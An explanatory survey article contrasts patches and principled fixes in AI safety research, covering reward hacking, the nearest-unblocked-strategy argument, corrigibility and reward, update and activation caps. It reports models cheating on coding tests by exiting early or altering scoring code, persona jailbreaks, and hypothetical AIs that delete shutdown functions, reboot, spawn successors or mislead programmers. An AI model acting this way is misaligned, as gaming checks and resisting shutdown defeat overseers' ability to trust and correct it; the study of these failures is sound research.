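# Partial patches and principled solutions in AI safety research: how each has fared

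## What separates a patch from a principled solution?

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. Much of this work starts from a failure that somebody has seen or can foresee. A patch simply blocks the bad behaviour, and is usually quick to develop. A principled solution requires researchers to work out what causes the behaviour, remove that cause, and give some account of when their method should work, which is usually slow. Researchers often use "patch" as an insult and "principled" to praise methods that nobody has tried yet. Since at least the mid-2010s, they have disagreed about how much effort each approach deserves.

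### The robot that closes its eyes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explained many of the field's basic ideas with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose the robot learns by reinforcement learning. It would try things, receive a number called the reward after each step, and shift towards whatever brought higher rewards. It might earn one point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that sets how likely the robot is to take each action in each situation.

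A designer who wants a robot to keep an office clean cannot write code that measures cleanliness directly, so the designer rewards the robot when its camera shows no dirt. This score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designer wants. The robot can get full points in a filthy room by closing the cover over its camera. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The robot has not malfunctioned, because its training used only the score. DeepMind (2020) called this "specification gaming", compared it to a student copying someone else's homework, and had by then collected around 60 examples.

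Goodhart's law is the general version: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot that cleans well ordinarily uses a lot of bleach. But if training rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain, and the amount it uses will no longer show how well it cleans.

Language models do something close to this. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested several of them in small text grids. In one grid, the agent scores for tomato plants that look watered, and a bucket can make every plant look watered. With no training on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible score and 3.41 on a hidden score for the intended task. The prompts did not describe the intended task, which may explain part of that gap. In another grid, a boat race, the researchers told one model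 to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that a related model reached with no instructions. They then trained smaller models on the visible score. In the boat race, these models learned to step back and forth over a single tile that gave points. The visible score settled at about 22 for the two largest of them and the hidden score ended near zero, a gap that was not there before training.

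Fine-tuning is further, narrower training of an existing language model, and it changes the model's internal numbers. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of the conversation, such as "you clean offices; never cover the camera". It changes nothing inside the model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) prints a system prompt, used in a training experiment, that describes a way to cheat on tasks where the model must write code that passes some tests. The trick is to write code that quits and reports success before the tests can run. How often a model cheats can depend on the system prompt, so a cheating rate means little unless the prompt is given too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives rates for each prompt for a coding model after reinforcement learning, and the rate reached 49.8% under a prompt that matched the training.

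### Why a better proxy is rarely enough

The obvious remedy is to choose a better score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how good the score would have to be. Write J_true(π) for the total reward that the designer would expect policy π to deserve, and J_proxy(π) for the total that the proxy pays it. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

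J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the world worse.

Their example is a robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe because, although it sometimes scores two policies equally when one is better, it never scores the worse one higher. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher score for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0), even though the owner values the two rooms more (2 versus 1).

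That robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once a policy may also involve chance, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, leaving aside rewards that rate every policy the same. To see why in the simplest case, suppose the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither rates all policies the same. Then some policy is best on both, and some policy is worst on both. Suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both totals rise from their lowest to their highest values. Any other policy matches the coin-tosser's true total at some setting α and its proxy total at some setting β. If α and β differ, a coin set halfway between them beats that policy on one total and loses to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption.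 So α equals β for every policy, and the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues extended the result to policies that depend only on the present situation.

In other words, a score that is safe however hard one optimises it is either useless or as good as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a hackable proxy won't be hacked if training never comes across the bad policy. But the theorem does rule out a score that is merely simpler than the true reward and still safe against every policy. The remaining options are to limit the policies, limit the optimisation, or stop relying on a reward.

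### Three scales

"Principled" bundles together at least three properties, and they come apart.

One difference is how far a fix addresses the cause of a problem rather than its symptom. The robot's symptom is the closed shutter, and the cause is that its reward depends on a picture of the floor when the designer cares about the floor itself. Amodei and colleagues thought it more fruitful to look for general causes, such as goals that the agent can observe only in part, than to treat each bad objective as one designer's mistake and correct it case by case. Arbital's *Ad-hoc hack (alignment theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a fix aimed at the symptom: a special case added to something that ought to have a simple structure, like a rule for choosing with an exception that applies only on Tuesdays. According to the entry, such exceptions tend to break other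 things, but a strange hack can still be worth finding because it shows that at least one system has the behaviour one wants.

Fixes also differ in whether they come with a stated scope. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) follows computer security in arguing that every defence should come with a threat model, which states the conditions under which the defence should hold and what it then secures. For example, the developers of a defence for an image classifier might claim that the classifier will answer correctly as long as an attacker changes no pixel by more than a set amount. Without a threat model, the paper argues, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Patches can have a stated scope too. A known-incomplete fix is one whose developers know of cases it does not cover, and a good description of such a fix lists those cases.

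The last scale is whether a solution comes with a guarantee, which is a proved statement that a property holds whenever certain listed assumptions hold. Most problems with guarantees come from the assumptions. This scale is independent of the other two. For example, an engineer could prove that a particular bolt keeps a particular shutter open, and the bolt would still be a patch.

Here are three fixes for the robot.

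The engineer removes the shutter motor and bolts the cover open. This treats a symptom, and nobody has stated when it should work or proved that it does. If the camera cannot turn and the office contains nothing to hang over the lens, the fix may still last as long as the robot, which cannot close the cover without a motor however clever its policy becomes. The fix becomes useless if the robot is given an arm and a cloth, because it can then cover the lens.

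The exact reward is at the other extreme. Amodei and colleagues note that even when a robot sees its surroundings imperfectly, there is always some reward based on its actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. Roughly, one uses everything the robot has seen and done to estimate how likely the office is to be clean, and rewards the robot according to that probability. The robot then gains nothing by shutting its eyes, because doing so does not make the floor any more likely to be clean. This solution addresses the cause of the problem and is supported by a proof, but Amodei and colleagues call it "prohibitively hard to use in practice".

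Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose something in between. They start from a base policy, which for the robot could be a slow cleaning routine that the engineers already trust. Under that routine, clean pictures correlate with clean floors. They define hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward in this way and ending up with less true reward than the base policy gets. To prevent it, they subtract a penalty from the score, based on how often the new policy and the base policy visit each combination of situation and action. The penalty is largest when the new policy often does what the base policy almost never does (formally, it is the χ² divergence between the two policies' "occupancy measures"). The trusted routine hardly ever has the shutter closed, so the robot would be penalised heavily for keeping it closed. They proved a lower bound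 on how much the true reward improves when the penalised score is maximised. The penalty can be lighter when the correlation is stronger.

They tested this penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and on RLHF, the training of language models on human judgements. In all four, it gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty, which compares only the actions. However, the program estimates the penalty with a neural network, so the running system only approximates what the theorem covers. The method would also penalize an excellent new way of cleaning, because that too departs from the routine.

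| Fix | Treats | Scope stated? | Anything proved? | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt the shutter open | Symptom | No | No | Could last for years |
| Exact reward from all the robot has seen and done | Cause | Yes | Yes | Too hard to use |
| Penalty for straying from a trusted routine | The breakdown between score and goal | Yes | A floor under the improvement | Usable, but holds the robot near the routine |

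So how principled a fix is does not determine how well it will fare, since a principled fix can be useless and an ad hoc one can last.

### How to tell whether a fix worked

For that one has to look at what happened to it, and four questions cover most of what matters.

One way to tell a patch from a principled solution is to check whether it survives evaluation aimed at it. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive evaluation, meaning attacks designed against the particular defence by people who know how it works. Rerunning old attacks shows very little. The test also has to run long enough. Çağatan and Zhao tried to stop one model from taking an unsafe shortcut by adding a prompt that told it to explore and to question the obvious move. The model explored more at first but then found the shortcut and settled on it as before, so a shorter experiment would have made the prompt look successful.

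One test is whether a fix keeps working as models become more capable. *Patch resistant*, a reference page on the AI safety forum LessWrong, predicts that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of ability will probably break at a higher one. The evidence for this is limited. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites several studies in which reward hacking became more strategic as models became more capable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with extra reinforcement learning. But these figures cover one model family on one benchmark, and the two models differ in training rather than size. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from them.

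One way to judge a fix is by its safety tax, the performance, money or time that somebody gives up to make a system safer. A robot that stays close to the plodding routine is safe partly because it rules out some actions that would have worked well.

Another test is whether the failure reappears elsewhere after the fix. For example, a robot with its shutter bolted open can still sweep dirt under a rug. *EvalSafetyGap* usefully asks that any sound report of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

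The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A fix has held within its scope if people seriously tried to defeat it under the conditions its authors set and failed, and it is broken if they succeeded. As Carlini and colleagues put it, an attack outside the stated threat model may be important news, but it does not break the defence. If the authors stated no scope, the only fair standard is the use they proposed. A fix has moved the failure if the behaviour it targets has stopped but the same cause now produces a different one. Every other fix counts as never properly tested, including those with excellent results against weak tests.

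A finding that a method "held" is always provisional. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because proving it would mean showing that no attack works, and researchers can only report that the attacks tried so far have failed. A good score can also be an accident. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, where the safe behaviour is not to resist being switched off, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect and moved onto it.

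### What the record leaves out

Published research is a skewed sample of fixes. An attack that breaks a respected defence makes a good paper, while a fix that has worked for three years inside a company probably gets no paper. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences against inputs designed to fool a model. The researchers read the paper on each defence, looking for reasons it might fail. They say they could not evaluate every defence from the preceding years, and they do not claim that the techniques they attacked have no merit. Thirteen defences chosen and studied this way cannot give a failure rate for the field.

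Papers that introduce a fix are biased in the opposite direction, towards making it look effective, because the researchers are testing their own work. Carlini and colleagues complained in 2019 that most proposed defences soon turned out to have had incorrect or incomplete evaluations. The two biases do not cancel, because the first affects which fixes get retested and the second affects the original results.

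Ideas that never reached a working system are the hardest to judge, because they have had no chance to fail in use. For example, no office has a cleaning robot that runs on the exact reward, so there are no cases of one closing its eyes. A simple count of failures would therefore rank the exact reward above every fix that anyone has tried.

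## Why did some researchers expect patches to fail?

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out the main argument against patches. Suppose a program picks whichever plan scores highest, and its developers dislike the plan it picks. They forbid that plan or subtract a penalty from its score. The program still scores every other plan as before, so it moves to the best plan the patch doesn't cover. That plan will probably resemble the old one, because whatever made the old plan score well tends to make similar plans score well too.

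The entry's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When it has more computing power, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers set a penalty of 100 points for that. It then considers cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it looks into inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any drug on people, and it plans an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise that too, and it goes back to taking out the garbage. The patches seem to have worked until the AI becomes too capable for the programmers to edit and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

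### Counting the bans

If an optimiser scores three harmful plans at 100, 99 and 98 and the plan its developers intended at 60, it picks the plan that scored 100. If the developers ban that plan, it picks the one that scored 99, which may do just as much harm, and after a second ban it picks the one that scored 98. The developers get the plan they intended only after a third ban, and until then they have gained almost nothing. Penalties also have to cover all three harmful plans, and they have to be large enough. Taking 30 points off each harmful plan leaves them at 70, 69 and 68, all still above 60.

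If each ban covers one plan, the developers need a ban for every harmful plan that outscores the best acceptable one. If one plan in a hundred is like that, they need three bans for 300 plans and 300 bans for 30,000. The number of possible plans also grows very fast with the number of steps in each plan. Four choices at each of ten steps give about a million plans, and twenty steps give about a trillion.

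Developers ban categories of plans rather than individual plans, and a good category catches many at once. But the bans together have to catch every harmful plan, because the optimiser picks the best-scoring plan that is left. If each harmful plan has a 99% chance of falling under some ban, and these chances are independent, then the bans cover all three harmful plans 97% of the time. They cover all 300 only about 5% of the time. Real bans are not independent, so the 5% is not a forecast, but more options still mean more chances to miss a harmful plan.

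Arbital's preferred alternative is to list what the system may do. In the example, a list containing only the intended plan works no matter how many harmful plans there are. It also rules out any good plan that nobody thought to list.

The argument doesn't apply when a developer can check every option or define the goal exactly. In tic-tac-toe, a developer can ban the centre square and check that no other square plays almost the same role. Chess has too many positions to check this way, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a developer can give a chess program the right goal without listing bad moves. The argument does apply to a goal like "make people happy", which has no exact definition and can be pursued in too many ways to check.

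Something like this failure happened in a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed a fleet that used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones from the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap down, but Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

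### Could the system learn what the bans have in common?

Stuart Armstrong, then of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that an AI might learn a general rule from a list of patches. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase and is given a rule against breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the list of banned colours grows. A robot that looked for the rule behind the list could conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Even the rule about white vases takes some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any light. Armstrong hoped that a system given enough varied bans might go much further and infer prohibitions that nobody had written, such as one against imprisoning children. He left open whether it could do so without simply learning to manipulate the people who write the bans.

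Much depends on which rule is easiest to learn. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for each colour, which supports Armstrong's view. But if people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than any rule about what those people want.

Arbital's argument for pessimism here is that human concepts hide a lot of detail. "Poisonous" is one word, but it covers a very complicated set of molecules. "Do this, but not in a weird, worthless way" also sounds simple, but a set of labelled examples probably won't capture everything a person means by it.

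### What "patch-resistant" means

Researchers who make this argument call some problems "patch-resistant". LessWrong defines a patch-resistant problem as one where the speaker thinks most simple or naive solutions will fail and recreate the difficulty somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. For example, someone can believe that a system that fully understood human values would have no trouble with unblocked strategies, and still call the problem patch-resistant because nobody knows how to build that system.

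The page traces most alleged cases to two sources. One is that some strategies, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Suppose programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more while running. The programmers then add a penalty of a million points for deleting or blocking the function, so the AI lets the shutdown finish and then reboots itself. When they also penalise running after a shutdown, the AI builds a second agent to carry on the work while it is technically off.

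The other source is that what people want is complicated. An AI that maximises smiles may propose holding people's lips in place with metal pins. If the programmers switch the goal to the brain states behind smiling, it proposes giving people heroin, and if they exclude drugs, it proposes a genetic modification. Each simple goal is maximised by an outcome people would hate, so the problem arises even though the AI has no obstacle to get round.

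The historical comparison made on LessWrong is with early AI research on reasoning. For example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who tried to express this in formal logic had to keep adding special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent how events depend on one another, later handled it compactly. Patches had failed, but a different approach solved the problem. At the time, though, it must have been hard to tell whether the logicians needed a few more rules or a different idea.

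### The toaster with a refrigerator in it

Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues applied this reasoning to deception in *Corrigibility* (2015). Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its developers. Three of the four researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the theory of advanced AI, and the fourth was Armstrong.

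An agent might maximise a different goal from the one its programmers meant to give it. If they found out, they would change the goal, which would be a loss by the agent's current goal. The agent therefore has an incentive to make them believe that all is well. If the programmers add a penalty for deception, the agent might gain 50 points by keeping its goal and lose 1,000 by deceiving them. It then won't do anything that meets their definition of deception, but it can still gain the 50 points by misleading them in a way the definition doesn't cover. The penalty doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the programmers, and it gives the agent a reason to search for unusual ways of misleading them.

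Soares and colleagues thought it a mistake to build a system that looks for ways to harm its makers, even if the search never succeeds. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, when the toaster needs a better design.

This seems right about toasters, but many safe machines do hold back a force. A boiler holds back steam and has a relief valve, and nobody calls that a bad design. But steam can't search for a way around the valve, so the argument is only as strong as the assumption that an AI system will search for a way around its patches. Soares and colleagues also had no finished alternative, since none of the utility functions they tried for a shutdown button met all their requirements.

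One reply is that a system might come to value honesty for its own sake. It would then use its intelligence to catch its own misleading plans, and a smarter system would be better at this. But developers can only penalise the deception they notice, so training might instead produce a system that avoids getting caught.

### What the unhackability theorem adds

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues comes closest to proving the pessimists' view. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Their abstract mentions only the constant case.

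Apart from the coin-tossing argument, one can see why from the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum. Write F(s, a) for how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

so a reward function is just a list of weights on those frequencies. If two lists really differ, and the robot can adjust its behaviour a little in any direction, then some adjustment raises one total and lowers the other.

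The theorem also covers patched rewards, because a patched reward is still a reward. Suppose a cleaned room is worth 1 point to the owner and a broken vase costs the owner 3. The designer's reward counts only rooms, and a patch then subtracts 2 points for each broken vase. The patch is a clear improvement, but if the robot changes its routine to clean five more rooms and break two more vases, its score rises by 1 (5 − 4) while the owner loses 1 (5 − 6). Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem still holds when considering only policies that already score near the top, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

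Training may still never find the bad change. The theorem also applies to more than patches, since a reward derived from an elegant theory is just as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues also proved, however, that some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists when there are only finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that prefers one of them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The optimiser with four plans also had a finite list, so three bans were enough.

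An imperfect patch can still be good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates the patching. The method trains a policy on a human-written reward, compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and uses preferences between the two to learn a correction, which mostly lowers the reward for steps that the original reward rated too highly. It then repeats the process.

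In simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic and a small gardening task, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. With longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies did as well or better, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The proof of unhackability covers only two policies, the trained one and the reference. The preferences were also simulated from the true reward, which developers don't normally have.

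### Messy and principled AI

Even people who accepted the argument disagreed about what to do next. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed for years with several people at MIRI about whether to work on aligning "messy" AI, the kind produced by gradient descent or brute-force search, or to develop "principled" AI from theories like Bayesian probability. Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the field, listed the intuitions on each side and counted patch resistance among those that both sides shared.

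MIRI's side worried that if nobody understands a system, nobody can give a good account of why it should be aligned. If researchers first worked out an idealised procedure for reasoning and then built something close to it, they would know why the system did what it did. Christiano's side argued that because safety researchers are a small share of AI researchers, they probably can't outbuild everyone else with a separate kind of AI, so they should look for ways to align whatever technique works. If that is impossible, finding out exactly why would be valuable. They also thought good reasoning might be messy in its details, as biology is. Taylor thought the programmes could fit together, with researchers using theory to find simple rules of reasoning and Christiano's methods to build those rules into competitive systems.

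In an exchange of comments on Arbital, Christiano agreed that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and so doubted that anybody sensible would build such a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI would maximise anything over a large space of options. He expected that it would, even in designs where the AI is meant to do what its overseer would approve of.

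### Do trained language models meet the conditions?

The argument that patches fail assumes that the system searches hard for ways to reach its goal, that the goal stays fixed while the bans change, and that each ban covers only part of the fault. How well the argument describes the messy systems that developers went on to build depends on how far these assumptions hold for them.

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of search, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) links this training to the gap in cheating between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes models that modified tests or scoring code, often successfully, on tasks METR had designed to be robust to cheating.

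Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came close to testing the whole argument. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with later amendments removed, and trained a language model to score well under each. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a written ban to its prompt and gave no reward to plans that broke it. On the real regulations, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed. Without training, the same model found 43% when given a growing list of bans, so the extra search during training helped it find more loopholes.

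In five of these systems they continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. In the drug patent and credit card systems, it adapted its wording to the bans and kept the underlying trick. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model found overall, as one would expect if raising a penalty doesn't widen what it covers. These results come from a simulator run by another language model, and Liu and colleagues present them as evidence of a mechanism rather than a measure of real damage.

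The goal in that experiment stayed fixed because the simulator and its scoring rules never changed. It is less clear that a trained model has a fixed goal of its own. Cheating rates vary a lot with the system prompt, which would be odd if the model were single-mindedly maximising one goal. Training can also change what a model tends to pursue, whereas the AI in Arbital's story keeps its old goal as more penalties are added.

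Language models may also read a ban more broadly than its wording, as Armstrong hoped. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, OpenAI's model o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task about speeding up training. Telling it explicitly to train a model and not copy the reference one made no difference. Adding a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification cut the cheating to three runs in ten. Ten runs are very few, though, and a model that only maximized its score would also avoid disqualification.

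Sometimes developers can finish the list of bans. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes coding tasks in which agents copied a published fix instead of working one out. The developers used a separate "hack agent" to look for leaks, closed the ones it found and ran it again, until it could find no working exploit in any of the environments. They also trained the model on alignment data and kept auditing it during training. This approach is feasible because a coding environment is small enough to search, although a stronger hack agent might still find an exploit.

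## Have caps, clips and tripwires held up?

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested searching a training environment for leaks and closing them. They called this "careful engineering" and included it in a list of ten preliminary remedies for reward hacking. They described a weakness in eight of the ten.

| Remedy | Idea | Weakness they stated |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward function | Make the reward an agent that looks for ways the system is fooling it | It has to be more powerful than the system it checks |
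| Model lookahead | Penalise plans to tamper with the reward before the tampering happens | None |
| Adversarial blinding | Keep the agent from understanding where its reward comes from | None |
| Careful engineering | Test and verify the code, and isolate the agent from its reward signal | It will miss some bugs |
| Reward capping | Limit the maximum reward | The robot can still close its eyes, and the limit may have to apply to the total |
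| Counterexample resistance | Harden learned rewards against inputs that fool them | It covers only some reward hacking |
| Multiple rewards | Combine several proxies | One bad behaviour may fool them all |
| Reward pretraining | Learn the reward first, then freeze it | The reward can't improve afterwards |
| Variable indifference | Stop the agent from trying to influence certain things, such as its reward function | Developers may target the wrong variables |
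| Tripwires | Plant a weakness, watch it, and stop the agent if it takes advantage | A capable agent may see the trap and cheat elsewhere |

Reward capping and tripwires are among the simplest ideas here, and researchers have tried several versions of each. They have also limited other quantities, such as how much one training step can change a policy.

### Capping rewards

A reward cap works well against exploits that yield huge rewards but rarely succeed. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for honest cleaning and 1,000,000 for triggering a bug in the scoring code, but only one attempt in a thousand triggers it. Trying for the bug is then worth 1,000 points on average, ten times as much as cleaning. If the designer caps the reward at 100, trying for the bug is worth 0.1 points on average, so the robot cleans.

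Caps don't give the robot a reason to clean rather than close its camera cover. At a point a minute, it gets 480 points in an eight-hour shift with the cover closed, and perhaps 400 if it cleans. Capping each minute's reward does nothing, because the robot never gets more than a point a minute. Capping the whole shift at 400 makes the two strategies score the same, so the robot has no reason to close the cover but also no reason to clean.

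The best-known limit on rewards was meant to let one learning rate work across many games, not to prevent cheating. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) trained the same design of agent on 49 Atari games. Some games award points in ones and others in thousands, and a learning rate that suits one kind can make training fail on the other, so the paper clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

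Clipping rewards changes the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost is worth 200, so ten pellets bring half as much as one ghost. After clipping, each pellet and each ghost is worth 1, so ten pellets bring ten times as much as one ghost. The clipped reward ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order, which makes it a hackable proxy for the game's score. Mnih and colleagues noted when they described the method that their agent couldn't tell big rewards from small ones, so they knew the fix was incomplete.

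Van Hasselt and colleagues (2016) removed the need for reward clipping in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Their method, PopArt, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the network's prediction target, which is the total future reward. It keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of those totals. The network outputs a normalised number n, and the prediction is σn + μ. μ and σ change as the agent improves, and each change would disturb every prediction the network has already learned, so PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at the same time to cancel the effect. For example, if μ is 10 and σ is 100, an output of 2 means a prediction of 210. If μ then moves to 50 and σ to 200, PopArt changes the last layer so that the same input gives 0.8, which still means 210.

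PopArt did as well overall as clipping across the Atari games, and it changed how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards ate pellets and ignored the ghosts, while the agent with PopArt chased them.

This is a fairly clean case of a principled solution replacing a patch, because PopArt deals with the scale of the numbers, which caused the trouble. But it only makes an agent follow the score more faithfully, so it would not stop an agent in the boat race from going back and forth over one tile.

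No one has properly tested capping as a protection against reward hacking. The two weaknesses that Amodei and colleagues named still seem real, and the Atari work showed a third, that a cap can itself make the proxy worse.

### Clipping updates

Another kind of clip appears in much of the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models. It comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), by Schulman and colleagues, and the method usually goes by the initials PPO. Training on a batch of experience gets unreliable if the policy moves far from the one that produced the batch. PPO compares the new policy with the old one through a ratio,

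r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

which is how much more likely the new policy is to take action a in situation s. Let A be the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO then maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where ε is usually 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, the policy gains by raising it to 12% and gains nothing by going further.

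The clip does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one, although many people thought it did. At the start of each update every ratio equals 1, so the clip is inactive and a large step can move a ratio well past the limit. Once a ratio is past the limit, the objective is flat, so it provides no gradient to bring the ratio back. The network also uses the same parameters for every situation, so a step that helps with one action can push the ratio for another out of range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) and found that the clip alone did not keep policies close. They also found that much of PPO's advantage over an older method came from implementation details, such as reward scaling and lowering the learning rate over time.

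In 2025, several groups changed the clip for language models, where each action is a token, roughly a word or a piece of one. DAPO points out that an upper limit of 1.2 restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8, which kept the model's answers more varied during training. MiniMax found that the clip was discarding words like "However", which are rare but often mark the point where a model reconsiders. Its method, CISPO, limits the weight of such tokens but never drops them. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

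All of this concerns stable and efficient training. The clip isn't a safety measure, because it limits the size of each update but not where the updates lead. An action such as cheating can go from a probability of 0.1% to about 85% in 37 updates that each raise it by a fifth. The penalty that RLHF usually adds for drifting from the original model does affect where the updates lead.

### Capping activations

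Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can often find a pattern across thousands of these numbers, called a direction, that tracks a trait of the model's behaviour. They can then measure the pattern's strength and limit it while the model runs.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a chatbot's activations that tracks whether it is behaving as its usual self. They prompted three open models to play 275 characters, including consultants, ghosts and pirates, and recorded the activations. Their axis runs from the average activation for those characters to the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the ordinary end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model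 about its own consciousness.

To stop the drift, they changed the activations h at each step by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading along it and τ is a threshold. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. A reading of 7 stays as it is, and a reading of 3 goes up to 5. (So this "cap" is really a floor. Reversing the direction of the axis turns it into a ceiling.) They took τ from the 25th percentile of readings over 912,000 responses and applied the rule at 8 of the 64 layers of the model Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

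Lu and colleagues mainly tested the cap on jailbreaks that tell the model to play somebody who would help with a harmful request. Without the cap, these got harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That is a large effect for such a simple method, though cutting a rate of 65.3% by 60% still leaves about 26%. They chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same measures, so the reported reduction is probably a little high.

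They also replayed some worrying conversations with the cap on. In one, the uncapped Qwen had told a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were "touching the edges of something real". With the cap, it hedged and suggested healthier behaviour.

The axis measures distance from the ordinary assistant, which is only a proxy for harm. Angel and demon personas sit about equally far away, so the cap pulls both back, though only the demon is much of a problem. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in another language lies below the English threshold, the cap will keep altering responses that were fine.

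Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used the same method against cheating. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Using earlier attempts at such tasks, they derived a direction from the difference between passages where the model decided to cheat and passages where it declined to. When they translated this direction into words, "trick" and "disguise" ranked near the top. They capped the direction at one layer while the model reasoned.

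| Method | Cheating on broken tasks | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 75% |
| Written principles against cheating, in the prompt | 2% | Not compared here |
| Activation caps | 3% or lower | No significant change |
| A constant push along the best direction found by training | 0% | 82% |

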